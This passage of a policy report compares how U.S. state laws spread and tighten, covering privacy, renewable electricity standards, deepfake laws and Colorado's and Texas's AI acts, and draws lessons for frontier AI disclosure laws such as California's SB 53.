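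Vermont is also a test of McMahon-Howard's advice to hold out for the strong version. The law Scott signed in June 2026 is among the broadest in the country, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but it has neither of those two provisions, and EPIC had urged legislators to reject it. Holding out got Vermonters a better law than copying Virginia in 2021 would have, but it also delayed their protection by years, since the law takes effect only in 2028.

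By late 2026 California was no longer the strictest state on every point. Newsom vetoed a bill that would have banned the sale of sensitive data, calling the categorical ban "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*. Maryland already had such a ban, and Delaware had just passed a narrower one.

Congress could undo all of this tightening. EPIC warns that a federal bill, the SECURE Data Act, would preempt Delaware's law and stop states from going further. Johnson wants Congress to preempt every state privacy law and draw on the provisions most of them share. A common state template can therefore make it easier to write a weak federal law that bars stricter state laws, because supporters can present the federal law as what the states have already chosen.

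## Renewable electricity targets and competitive tightening

State renewable electricity laws have tightened more than state privacy laws, and they have done so without a federal statute like the one that kept the car standards aligned. More than half the states have required electricity companies to get a minimum share of their power from renewable sources, and many have raised that share several times. Others have frozen or repealed the requirement.

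### How the targets work

A renewable portfolio standard requires companies that sell electricity to homes and businesses to get a set share of it from sources such as wind and sunlight. The share usually rises each year until it reaches a final target. Companies use renewable energy certificates to prove that they have complied. A wind farm earns one certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates and can sell the certificate separately from the electricity.

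Many states let a company that is short of certificates pay a fixed sum for each missing one. Suppose a company sells 1 million megawatt-hours a year under a 30 percent target, so it needs 300,000 certificates. If it has only 280,000 and the payment is $40, it owes $800,000. The payment also caps the price of certificates, because no company would buy one for $45 when it could pay the state $40.

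The size of the payment for missing a target can matter as much as the target. *U.S. State Electricity Resource Standards* (Barbose, 2026), the annual survey from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reports that certificates in New England sell for about $40, just below the payment in the larger states. Delaware and Maryland set lower payments than other states in their region, and their companies fall far short of the targets because paying is cheaper than buying certificates.

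### From Iowa to more than half the states

Iowa's 1983 law is a doubtful starting point for renewable electricity targets, although most histories begin there. Davies points out in *State Renewable Portfolio Standards* that the law only allowed Iowa's utility regulator to order companies to buy renewable power. The 105-megawatt figure came in the early 1990s, as a limit on how much the regulator could order. An Iowa official told Davies's research assistant that the agency began to read the limit as a requirement in 1997.

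Davies counts three states with standards in 1996, twelve in 2000 and thirty-seven by early 2012, seven of them with voluntary targets. According to Stokes and Breetz (2018), in *Politics in the U.S. energy transition*, many states were opening their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s, and all but one of the standards passed before 2000 were part of a larger bill on that subject. Later adopters mostly passed separate laws. Hardly any state has adopted a standard since Kansas in 2009, and the total levelled off at a little over half the states.

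### Targets that kept rising

States that already had standards kept changing them. These are some of their successive targets for the renewable share of electricity, with the year each became law in brackets.

| State | Successive targets |
|---|---|
| California | 20% by 2017 (2002), 20% by 2010 (2006), 33% by 2020 (2011), 50% by 2030 (2015), 60% by 2030 (2018) |
| Colorado, large private utilities | 10% by 2015 (2004), 20% by 2020 (2007), 30% by 2020 (2010) |
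| Hawaii | 20% by 2020 (2004), 40% by 2030 (2009), 100% by 2045 (2015) |

California's 2018 law also set a goal of supplying all retail electricity from carbon-free sources by 2045. Sixteen states now have a clean electricity standard of this broader kind, which typically counts nuclear power.

In 2006 the political scientist Barry Rabe compared the rising targets to a multistate "race to the top". Davies tested that description against the laws and amendments passed up to 2011 and rejected it. Nearly 80 percent of amendments raised the target, and almost a tenth lowered it. But 18 of the 26 amendments that raised a target also gave companies more time to meet it, almost six extra years on average. Those 26 amendments increased the average required growth in the renewable share from 1.47 to 1.74 percentage points a year.

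Davies's test is demanding because it requires nearly all states to converge on ever stricter rules. A ratchet is a looser test, and the amendments came fairly close to meeting it. New adoptions did not, because many late adopters set lower targets than states that had acted in the 1990s.

The laws have also moved further apart since 2011, even though the strictest standard in the country rose greatly. Barbose finds that sixteen states now have final targets of at least 50 percent, while an older group stopped at roughly 15 to 25 percent.

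### What a percentage leaves out

A target's strictness depends on how much renewable power the state already has and how long companies have to comply:

required growth per year = (target share − present share) / years remaining

In 2007 California and Colorado both had renewable electricity targets of 20 percent, but California had to increase its share about twice as fast. It already got about 12 percent of its electricity from renewable sources other than hydropower and had three years left, so it needed about 2.7 percentage points a year. Colorado started from 2.5 percent and had thirteen years, so it needed about 1.3 points a year.

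Davies uses the term "salience distortion" for the gap between a law's headline figure and what it requires. For example, some laws count power plants that existed before the law passed, or accept sources that are not renewable. Of 36 laws Davies had scored earlier, four had no distortion, and fourteen had a moderate amount or more.

Parinandi, Hoose and Sohn (2024), in *Pro-Carbon Policymaking in Renewable Portfolio Standards*, examined provisions that favoured fossil fuels in states' renewable electricity standards between 1983 and 2011. They found that states with high coal production adopted such provisions to protect the industry before the Obama administration could act on electricity. A count of states that adopted standards would include these laws as examples of renewable energy policy spreading.

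Greenstone and Nath (2019), in *Do Renewable Portfolio Standards Deliver?*, estimated how much renewable electricity state standards required beyond what states already had. On average, this was only 1.8 percentage points seven years after a standard passed and 4.2 points after twelve years. Retail prices were 11 percent higher after seven years. Barbose puts the cost of compliance at about 5 percent of the average electricity bill, but that figure leaves out some wider costs and benefits. Greenstone and Nath's price estimate compares states with and without standards, which may differ in other ways that affect prices.

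### Why states adopted and tightened the standards

Legislators often promoted the standards as a way to attract jobs. *Why Do States Adopt Renewable Portfolio Standards?* (Lyon and Yin 2010) found that states with high unemployment were slower to adopt them, the opposite of what we would expect if states were competing for jobs. Davies reports that a typical rise in unemployment, 1.24 percentage points, cut the odds of adoption by 65 percent. A typical increase in Democrats' share of the legislature roughly tripled the odds.

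The strictness of a law is harder to predict than its adoption. Carley and Miller (2012) found that only citizens' ideology, the state's economic output per person and the passage of time helped to explain strictness. They suggested that some legislators had chosen designs that worked mainly as symbols for liberal voters. Legislatures controlled by Democrats also seem to set more ambitious targets, although Republican legislatures passed standards too.

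Carley and colleagues found that conditions within a state influenced amendments to its targets more than other states' choices did, which suggests that states did not raise their targets mainly to outbid each other. Competition for jobs probably did more to help legislators win support for the laws than to make them tighten the targets.

A more likely reason is that a percentage is easy to raise. California could raise its target from 33 to 50 percent by changing a number and a date, while keeping the same certificates and regulators. Campaigners could easily compare states' targets. Officials can also check whether each company has met the target, as in the California Energy Commission's *Renewables Portfolio Standard 2021–2024 Retail Sellers Procurement Verification Staff Draft Report*, which covers 50 electricity sellers.

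Falling costs also made higher targets easier to accept. Electricity from new large solar farms became more than 80 percent cheaper during the 2010s, and federal tax credits reduced the cost of both wind and solar. Texas met its 2015 target in 2008. When companies reach a target early, raising it costs them less than supporters and opponents expected when the original target passed.

### Laws that create their own supporters

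A law can also change who lobbies for the next one. Political scientists call this policy feedback, and it is central to Leah Stokes's *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020), a book about state clean energy laws. Stokes interviewed 108 people and studied Texas, Kansas, Arizona and Ohio in detail, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Energy Policy*.

Texas is an example of this feedback. In 1999, while utilities and industrial companies were busy fighting over opening the electricity market, environmental groups got a renewable target into the same bill. Stokes uses the term "fog of enactment" for such cases, in which a law is technical and its subject is new, so its future opponents may not see how it will affect them. Wind farms then brought jobs and tax revenue to rural Republican districts. A Republican senator from one of those districts sponsored the target's 2005 expansion, as Stokes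 recounts in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *How Interest Groups Shape U.S. Clean Energy Policy*.

Supporters of California's law also defended it because it created jobs in the state. Electricity generally had to be delivered into the California market to count fully towards the target, which encouraged companies to build there. Construction unions gained well-paid work, and Stokes credits them with fending off attacks on the law and helping to expand it. A rule that let companies buy certificates from existing dams in Oregon would have created far fewer jobs for those unions.

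Opponents also learn from a law. The 2005 Texas bill was also meant to require some power from sources other than wind, mainly solar. According to Stokes, an industry lobbyist helped write the final text so that it used "goal" in one place and "target" in another. When regulators came to apply the law, the lobbyist argued that only the goal was binding. Legislators who had voted for the bill wrote to say they had intended a requirement, but the state never enforced one.

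### Reversals in Ohio, Kansas, West Virginia and Montana

Ohio passed its standard in 2008 with support from both parties. Its utilities had invested in keeping old coal plants open, and new wind power threatened to make those plants less profitable. In 2014 the legislature froze the annual targets for two years. A provision in a budget bill also roughly tripled the required distance between wind turbines and neighbouring property. Stokes says only two projects in the state would have qualified under the new rule.

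In 2019 Ohio cut its final target from 12.5 to 8.5 percent in a law that also subsidised coal and nuclear plants. A federal jury later convicted the speaker of the Ohio House of racketeering over a bribery scheme to pass that law.

In Kansas the wind industry was larger and fought harder, but it still lost. The 2009 law required 20 percent renewable power by 2020. On the first repeal vote that Stokes describes, Republicans split 44 to 44 on keeping the law. A bill to phase it out failed in the House by 60 votes to 63 in May 2014, according to Project Finance's *Efforts to Slow Renewable Energy*. Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy group tied to the oil and chemicals company Koch Industries, pressed Republicans to switch sides, and Republican legislators faced threats of well-funded primary challengers. The legislature made the target voluntary in 2015.

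West Virginia repealed its standard the same year. Its law had allowed companies to comply with advanced coal technology and natural gas, so it had required little or no renewable power. Stokes and Breetz describe the Kansas repeal as largely symbolic, because the state had already met its target, but argue that the reversals in West Virginia and Ohio held back wind power. Their argument is more plausible for Ohio, given how little West Virginia's law required. Montana repealed its law in 2021, six years after the requirement had reached its final level of 15 percent.

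Stokes argues that interest groups decided these contests, and that utilities and fossil fuel companies usually had more money and older ties to legislators. When they could not persuade legislators, they turned to public campaigns, party primaries and the courts. The Breakthrough Institute's review of the book, *Peering Through "The Fog of Enactment"*, praises its detail but finds it "at times a bit Manichean". Case studies of four states also cannot cleanly separate the effect of lobbying from the Republican Party's wider turn against climate policy. Still, Kansas is good evidence that a growing industry may not be enough to protect the law that helped it grow.

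### Repeals and increases in 2025 and 2026

Barbose counts 27 states and Washington, DC with mandatory standards as of April 2026. Since January 2025, states had enacted 16 of 187 proposed changes to their renewable or clean electricity standards. Of the six that the survey classes as major, four removed or weakened requirements:

- Arizona repealed its standard, which had reached its final target of 15 percent in 2025.
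- Connecticut reduced the requirement for its main class of renewable sources.
- North Carolina dropped an interim 2030 target for the utility Duke Energy but kept the one for 2050.
- New York eliminated the economy-wide carbon targets on which its electricity standards rest, with effects that are still unclear.

Of the other two, Maine extended its rising targets to 2040 and added a class that includes nuclear power, while Virginia required its largest utility to get more of its renewable power from small local projects. New Jersey froze its main 2026 targets at the 2025 level, a change the survey classes as minor.

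The remaining targets will be harder to meet than the earlier ones. Barbose estimates that states need about 70 terawatt-hours (70 million megawatt-hours) of new supply a year until 2030, compared with about 20 a year over the past five years. The standards also matter less to the industry they helped to create. They accounted for 34 percent of new renewable capacity in 2025, down from 60 to 70 percent in earlier years, because companies increasingly buy renewable power voluntarily. Wind and solar developers therefore have less reason than before to push for higher targets.

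### Which pressures would act on a disclosure law

A law like SB 53 has no equivalent of the renewable percentage. It does set a three-month interval between risk summaries, but shortening that to one month would triple the number of summaries without necessarily making any model safer. Legislators would have more ways to tighten a requirement for independent evaluation, such as requiring reviews more often or adding kinds of risk to test. An agency could still count the reviews more easily than it could judge their quality.

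Falling costs would have a weaker effect. Publishing a safety framework is already cheap for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, so lowering the cost would remove only a weak objection. Cheaper and faster testing could matter more for independent evaluation, because companies may worry that it will delay a model's release.

The closest counterparts to the wind developers are the auditors and evaluators who would be paid to do the outside checks a law requires. But they would be a much smaller group and could work from almost anywhere. A wind farm in rural Texas gave a Republican senator a local reason to defend the renewable electricity law, while an audit of a San Francisco company would bring nothing to that senator's district.

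Competition for jobs would push the other way. A renewable standard guarantees customers for a new industry, so legislators can present a higher target as a way to attract investment. A frontier AI law puts duties on the companies a governor wants to attract, as Healey's caution in Massachusetts shows. Those companies are also less likely than Texas utilities were in 1999 to overlook what a bill would do, because the laws apply to only a few of them and they already lobby on the details.

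## Laws on election deepfakes and sexual deepfakes

A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI to realistically show something that never happened. State laws on election deepfakes restrict fabricated media about candidates, usually in the months before a vote. State laws on sexual deepfakes punish people who make or share fabricated sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent.

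Laws on election deepfakes and sexual deepfakes have both spread much faster than renewable electricity standards did, in states run by either party. Sexual deepfake laws reached 46 states in about six years, two years faster than breach notification laws. But most of these laws apply to the person who makes or shares a fake, and states have been much slower to put duties on the companies whose tools and websites that person uses.

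### The first laws and the surge of 2024

Texas, Virginia and California passed the first deepfake laws in 2019, according to *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025), a study of 319 state bills. Texas made it a crime to publish a fabricated video of a candidate shortly before an election. Virginia extended its ban on sharing nude images without consent to fabricated ones. California passed one law on election deepfakes and one on sexual deepfakes in October 2019.

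| By | States with an election deepfake law | States with a sexual deepfake law |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | 2 | 2 |
| End of 2022 | 2 | no comparable count |
| End of 2023 | 5 | no comparable count |
| End of 2024 | 20 | 32 |
| End of 2025 | 27 | 46 |
| June 2026 | 32 | at least 46 |

The election figures are based on each state's first law in the *Tracker* of election bills from Public Citizen, an advocacy group, last updated on 15 June 2026. They include Hawaii, whose law a judge has since struck down, and leave out a Massachusetts law that expired after about ten weeks. Most of the figures for sexual deepfakes come from *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* on Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics. Public Citizen's *Tracker* of sexual deepfake bills also lists 46 states with laws in October 2025, all but Alaska, Missouri, New Mexico and Ohio.

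No other state passed an election deepfake law from 2020 through 2022. Three did in 2023 and fifteen in 2024, which forms the start of the S-curve that Gray described. In January 2024, a robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary (Kinzel 2025, *Vermont Senate votes for AI disclosure in political campaign ads*). It was also a presidential election year, and image generators had become cheap and easy to use. Many legislatures were therefore reacting to the same events, whether or not they copied one another.

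Party control made little difference to which states acted on election deepfakes. Of the fifteen that did so in 2024, seven had a Republican governor and legislature, six had a Democratic governor and legislature, and two had divided government. By contrast, only Democratic-controlled states have passed frontier AI laws.

### Why legislators moved so quickly

A deepfake law costs a state very little because it needs no new agency. Police, prosecutors and election officials already enforce similar rules. Ilana Beller of Public Citizen told WFTV, a Florida television station, that many of the sexual deepfake laws were updates to laws on revenge porn and child pornography. A state that already punished sharing nude images without consent could add a phrase covering computer-generated images, as Maryland did in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Congress, states crack down on AI sexual deepfakes*.

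The harm was also easy to see. Victims of sexual deepfakes, nearly all of them women and girls, could tell a committee what had happened to them, and legislators could easily imagine being the target of an election deepfake. Public Citizen reports that election deepfake laws had support from both parties in every state that passed one. Governors vetoed election deepfake bills in Louisiana in 2024 and Virginia in 2025, but Louisiana enacted one in 2026.

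Organised opposition was weak, partly because legislators exempted the groups most able to organise. Hawaii's 2024 election law exempted broadcasters, cable operators and satellite providers that had not helped create the fake. It also exempted online services and the developers of the technology used to make the fake, unless the service knew that the content was deceptive and meant to deceive residents. These companies therefore had little reason to fight the bill. The satirists it covered had no comparable lobby and challenged the law in court after it passed.

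### How the election laws differ

State election deepfake laws share a subject but differ in what they forbid, when they apply and who can enforce them.

| Law | What it requires | Period covered | State of mind | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2019 | Ban | 30 days before an election | Intent to harm a candidate or influence the result | Criminal |
| Minnesota, 2023 | Ban | 90 days before an election | Knowledge that it is fake, and intent to harm a candidate or influence the result | Criminal |
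| California, 2024 (AB 2839) | Ban, with a label required on satire | 120 days before an election and, in some cases, 60 days after | Malice | Civil suits, including by anyone who received the fake |
| Hawaii, 2024 | Ban unless labelled | February to the general election in even years | Recklessness | Criminal penalties, fines and civil suits |
| Vermont, 2026 | Label, with satire exempt | 90 days before an election | Knowledge | Fines, and court orders that candidates can seek |

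Someone who forwards a fake clip believing it is genuine would not commit a crime under Minnesota's amended law. Under Hawaii's law, the same person might have committed one if they had ignored an obvious risk that the clip was fake and would hurt a candidate.

MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports in *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* that most states now require a label and apply the rule for the 90 days before an election. The details of the label vary, and Colorado requires the file's metadata to name the AI tool and give the date and time of the deepfake's creation. MultiState lists four states that ban deceptive election deepfakes even with a label, including Texas, Minnesota and Maryland.

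Legal risk led some states that acted later to choose milder laws. One Vermont senator told Kinzel that senators there chose to require labels rather than ban deepfakes after the legislature's lawyers warned that a ban would draw more free speech objections. However, Maryland enacted a ban in May 2026, so not all later laws have been weaker.

### The rulings against California, Hawaii and Montana

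Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos, sued California in September 2024, on the day Newsom signed AB 2839. Newsom had singled out a Kohls parody as illegal under the new law, according to *Kohls v. Ellison*, a page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, whose lawyers represented Kohls. John Mendez, a federal trial judge in eastern California, blocked most of the law fifteen days after the signing, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it all down the following August in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025).

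The First Amendment protects most false statements about politics. AB 2839 also treated speech differently based on its subject, speaker and viewpoint, allowing fakes that flattered a candidate but not ones that hurt a candidate. California therefore had to show that the law served a compelling purpose by the least restrictive means, a test called strict scrutiny.

Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections but found that it had narrower options. It could have restricted only lies about when and where to vote, or only speech that actually intimidated voters or interfered with voting. It could have let only harmed candidates sue, or relied on fact-checking and public education.

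A companion law, AB 2655, required large online platforms to block or label election deepfakes. Mendez barred California from enforcing it against X and Rumble, relying on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. California appealed in September 2025, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, was still receiving briefs in March 2026 (WLF, *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta*, 2026).

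Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's law on 30 January 2026, three days before it was due to apply again. The law had looked easier to defend because it allowed any deepfake that carried a label. Park's ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), describes the images that one plaintiff wanted to post, including one of the governor holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels". She held that a compulsory label changes the speaker's message, and quoted Mendez's remark that it "would kill the joke". She also counted the exemptions for broadcasters and online services against the law, because they gave some speakers lighter rules than others. Those exemptions had probably made the bill easier to pass.

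In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) advises legislators to protect satire and to prefer public education and fact-checking where they would work. The state's expert in the California case had argued that political deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counter them, but Mendez found that California had not shown that milder methods would fail.

In Montana, a political committee altered photographs of candidates in campaign flyers to add pride flags and preferred pronouns, and three candidates complained under the state's 2025 law. Judge Susan Watters ruled for the committee on 16 September 2026, also under strict scrutiny, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, reports that the order cleared the committee and its treasurer to run the advertisements they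 had planned for the general election. The order protects only them, so Montana could still enforce the law against everyone else.

### Minnesota's law and the copies elsewhere

Minnesota's election law has survived, although it is stricter than Hawaii's. Its challengers have lost on preliminary questions, before courts reached free speech. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, refused to block the law in another suit that Kohls had joined, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reports. The lower court had found problems with the challengers' standing (their right to sue) and their claim of urgent harm.

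X filed its own suit against Minnesota. In December 2025 a judge found that X had not shown that the law could harm it, according to *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law* (Weld, 2025). MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that the judge threw out X's Section 230 claim but did not rule on its First Amendment claim.

When Mendez struck down California's law, similar laws in other states stayed in force. Park in Hawaii and Watters in Montana followed much the same reasoning, but only after someone sued in each state. Both states are in the Ninth Circuit, as California is. By contrast, if California loses its federal waiver for emission standards, other states can no longer enforce their copies of those standards.

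Maine, Vermont, Tennessee, Maryland and Louisiana still passed election deepfake laws in 2026, after the California and Hawaii rulings. Vermont's committee had the text of *Kohls v. Bonta* in its files by mid-January. The law exempts satire, and the legislature's summary lists only candidates whose appearance was misrepresented as able to seek a court order. Both features are consistent with Mendez's criticisms. But the Senate had already chosen to require labels in 2025, so the final ruling may have changed little.

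These cases matter for frontier AI laws because SB 53 also requires companies to publish information, and California is in the Ninth Circuit. Park relied on a 2024 decision in which that court applied strict scrutiny even to a transparency rule that compelled noncommercial speech. An AI developer could cite that decision against SB 53. California could reasonably reply that a safety framework describes a company's own commercial product, and that courts give states more room to require such disclosures.

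### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress followed the states on sexual deepfakes. At least 33 states had laws on them by the time President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025, according to Pluribus News. That is more than the average of about 25 states that Connor and Clauset found for policies that became national.

The act makes it a federal crime to publish real or fabricated intimate images of people without their consent. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Rosen (2025) points out that the act does not let victims sue, so they still depend on state law for damages.

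WashU Law's *Explicit Images* notes that Congress left the state laws in place. The number of states with sexual deepfake laws rose from 32 to 45 between January and July 2025. After the federal act, Texas created new offences for AI-generated sexual material that appears to show children. The federal law sets a minimum that states can exceed, which is what supporters of strict frontier AI laws would want from Congress.

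Congress has passed no comparable law on election deepfakes, although 32 states have acted. Public Citizen complained in *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* that the Trump administration and some Republicans in Congress were instead trying to cancel state AI laws. Sexual deepfakes were easier for Congress to address because banning the publication of fake nude images raises fewer free speech problems than banning fake campaign videos.

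### Duties on companies

Deepfake rules that put duties on companies are the most similar to SB 53, and they have spread much more slowly. By October 2025, Public Citizen's list of sexual deepfake bills included six aimed at platforms, and only California and Florida had enacted one. Nearly all of the 46 states, by contrast, had a law that applied to individuals and protected adults as well as children. In 2026 Vermont passed its election labelling law but let a separate bill on platforms die. Companies have opposed these rules, but Section 230 also makes state rules for platforms hard to enforce, and the federal 48-hour rule has made some of them less necessary.

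Minnesota went further in May 2026 by banning AI "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) described the law as unusual because it targets the provider of the technology. Legislators passed it by 197 votes to 1. xAI, the company that makes the Grok chatbot, sued five days before the ban took effect.

A judge has twice refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI nudification, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). In the second ruling, the judge reasoned that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have sued sooner. That reasoning does not settle whether the ban is constitutional.

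The Minnesota vote shows that a rule against a powerful company can pass almost unanimously when the harm is obvious and the company loses little by complying. xAI can comply by giving up one feature that few people would defend in a public hearing. By contrast, the Massachusetts Senate's proposal for independent reviews of catastrophic risk every 120 days would affect a developer's most important models for as long as it kept building them. Companies can openly oppose the reviews because of cost and delay, and nobody has yet been a victim of the disaster the reviews are meant to prevent.

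A disaster with identifiable victims could change this and lead states to pass frontier AI laws in quick succession, as the Biden robocall may have done for election deepfakes and the ChoicePoint breach did for data security. But the election deepfake laws of 2024 mostly required a label on an advertisement, and states rushing to regulate frontier AI might likewise adopt whatever text they could agree on fastest.

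## Colorado's retreat and the light-touch laws of Utah and Texas

Unlike deepfake laws, which each deal with one harmful use of AI, the laws passed in Colorado, Utah and Texas cover AI more generally, and legislators elsewhere have looked to each as a possible model. Colorado's 2024 act put duties on businesses that let AI influence important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Utah's act of the same year created an office that can relax existing rules for companies testing AI. Texas started with a bill close to Colorado's but passed a law that mostly punishes intentional harm. In May 2026 Colorado repealed its act before it had taken effect.

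### What Colorado asked of businesses in 2024

Colorado's act, SB 24-205, dealt with algorithmic discrimination, in which an AI system unlawfully disadvantages people because of their race, sex, disability or a similar trait. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education and health care.

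Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, and the developer trained it on records of past hires, who were mostly men. The software may rank women lower even if nobody intended it to. Under the 2024 act, both the developer and the employer (the "deployer") had to use reasonable care to protect applicants from that risk. The developer had to tell the employer about the software's known limits. The employer had to run a risk management programme, assess the software's effects every year, tell applicants it was using the software, and give those it rejected a way to correct their data and appeal.

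Banks, hospitals, landlords and school districts that used such software had similar duties. The act therefore covered far more organisations than a frontier AI law does, including many that had never considered themselves AI companies.

### Two years of delay, then repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024, and it was due to take effect in February 2026. In May 2025, he and other state leaders asked the legislature to delay it. A bill to revise the act failed that month, and in August a special session moved the start date to 30 June 2026.

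Polis then convened a work group that included consumer groups, hospitals, small businesses, large technology companies and venture capitalists. In March 2026 its members unanimously backed a replacement, according to CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026), a review of Colorado's AI legislation. xAI had meanwhile sued to stop the original act. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026).

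Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, had also sponsored the 2024 act. He told CBS News (2026) that the first law was "pretty aggressive" and said, "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time".

The new law covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, which CAID considers a narrower test. In the hiring example, the employer must still tell applicants about the software. If the employer rejects someone, it must explain the software's role within 30 days, and the applicant can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider. But neither the employer nor the developer has to look for bias in advance. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official summary, adds that until 2030 the attorney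 general must give a company 60 days to correct any fixable violation before suing.

Not every change favoured business. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the new law voids contract terms that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of the technology. A software developer therefore cannot shift that cost onto its customers by contract.

The new duties start on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Colorado is a clear case against a ratchet, because a legislature under the same party's control weakened its own law within two years. The new law still gives rejected applicants more protection than most states offer.

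### Virginia's veto and Connecticut's attempts

The Colorado act was part of an effort by legislators from several states to write a common framework. Connecticut's Senate passed a similar bill, SB 2, in April 2024, before Colorado's legislature acted, so a state that did not enact the template again did much to shape it, as Washington had with its privacy bill. Connecticut's House let SB 2 die without a vote and did the same with a new version in 2025. Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, had worried both times about the bill's effect on business.

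Legislators in more than a dozen states introduced bills on the Colorado model in 2025. Virginia came closest to enacting one when its legislature passed HB 2094, but Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it in March. He argued that the state would lose jobs and investment and that the bill would burden small firms without legal departments most. By June 2025 the effort to pass similar laws in other states had "so far come up short", according to Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill*.

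Party control explains these failures less well than it explains which states have passed frontier AI laws. Two of the three governors who resisted were Democrats, and one of them had signed the original law. All three worried about losing business, the pressure Shipan and Volden call economic competition.

### How the Texas bill changed

Texas was supposed to show that the Colorado model could work in a Republican state. Representative Giovanni Capriglione introduced the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (TRAIGA) in December 2024 as HB 1709. *H.B. No. 1709* shared Colorado's core requirements of reasonable care, yearly impact assessments and a risk management policy. It exempted small businesses and counted AI as a "substantial factor" only if the AI weighed more heavily than any other factor in the decision.

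That definition drew criticism from supporters of regulation. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, said a company could escape the law by having a human "rubber-stamp" whatever the software recommended (Meyer 2025, *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill*). Other critics thought the bill far too strict. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, pointed out that developers modify frontier language models almost monthly, so companies using them "can expect to be writing and updating these compliance documents constantly". Ball also called the bill an example of the Brussels effect, because its approach resembled the EU's AI Act.

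In March 2025 Capriglione replaced the bill with HB 149, which kept the same name. According to Pluribus News' *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas*, free-market groups had called the first version a "blue-state model that hampers innovation", and the Trump administration's preference for light regulation had strengthened their case. The new bill still let consumers appeal AI decisions and barred AI from discriminating by political viewpoint. Neither provision is in the final law, which the House approved by 121 votes to 17 in May.

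| | Colorado, 2024 act | Texas, first bill | Texas, final law | Colorado, 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the main private-sector rules cover | AI that is a substantial factor in a consequential decision | AI that is the weightiest factor in a consequential decision | AI that a company builds or uses with a forbidden intent | AI that materially influences a consequential decision |
| Duty to prevent unintended discrimination | Reasonable care | Reasonable care | None | None |
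| Impact assessments | Yearly | Yearly | None | None |
| Rights of a person the AI decided against | Explanation, correction and appeal | Appeal | None | Explanation, correction and human review |
| Right to sue under the law | None | None | None | None |

The lawyers Ferraro and Saber count Texas as the second state, after Colorado, with a comprehensive AI law. Texas kept its bill's name but dropped nearly all the duties the bill had taken from Colorado. A researcher using event-history analysis might still record the law as diffusion.

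### What TRAIGA prohibits and who enforces it

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* bans developing or deploying AI in a way intended to encourage suicide, violence or crime. It also bans developing or deploying AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, or with the "sole intent" of violating people's constitutional rights. The bill further bans developing or distributing AI solely to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes.

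Proving intent is difficult. If the hiring software in the earlier example marks women down by accident, nobody has broken TRAIGA, and under the law a disparate impact (a worse outcome for one group) is not enough by itself to prove intent. "Sole intent" is even harder to prove. The developer of an app that makes fake nudes but also retouches holiday photographs could probably argue that the app has another purpose, while Minnesota's 2026 ban on nudification tools applies to the feature itself.

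Some of the rules for state agencies apply regardless of intent. Agencies must tell people when they are dealing with AI, and may not use it for social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personal traits in ways that lead to unfair treatment. Health care providers must tell patients when they use AI in treatment. TRAIGA also overrides any city or county rule on AI.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, although licensing agencies can add sanctions afterwards on the attorney general's recommendation. A company has 60 days to fix a violation before the state can sue. Penalties then range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that could have been fixed, from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that could not, and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

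The law also contains a safe harbour that shields a company from liability if it discovers its own violation through testing or feedback from others. A company that finds the violation in an internal review is also protected if it substantially follows the AI risk guidelines of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, or another recognised framework. *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* (Ferraro and Saber, 2025) treats following NIST's guidelines as a separate defence, but the statute ties it to an internal review.

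Ferraro and Saber expect the state to investigate many companies and punish few. A single unsworn complaint is enough for the attorney general to demand documents on a system's purpose, training data and known limitations. These powers could matter more than the penalties, since a company may have to explain its system to the state even when nobody can prove bad intent.

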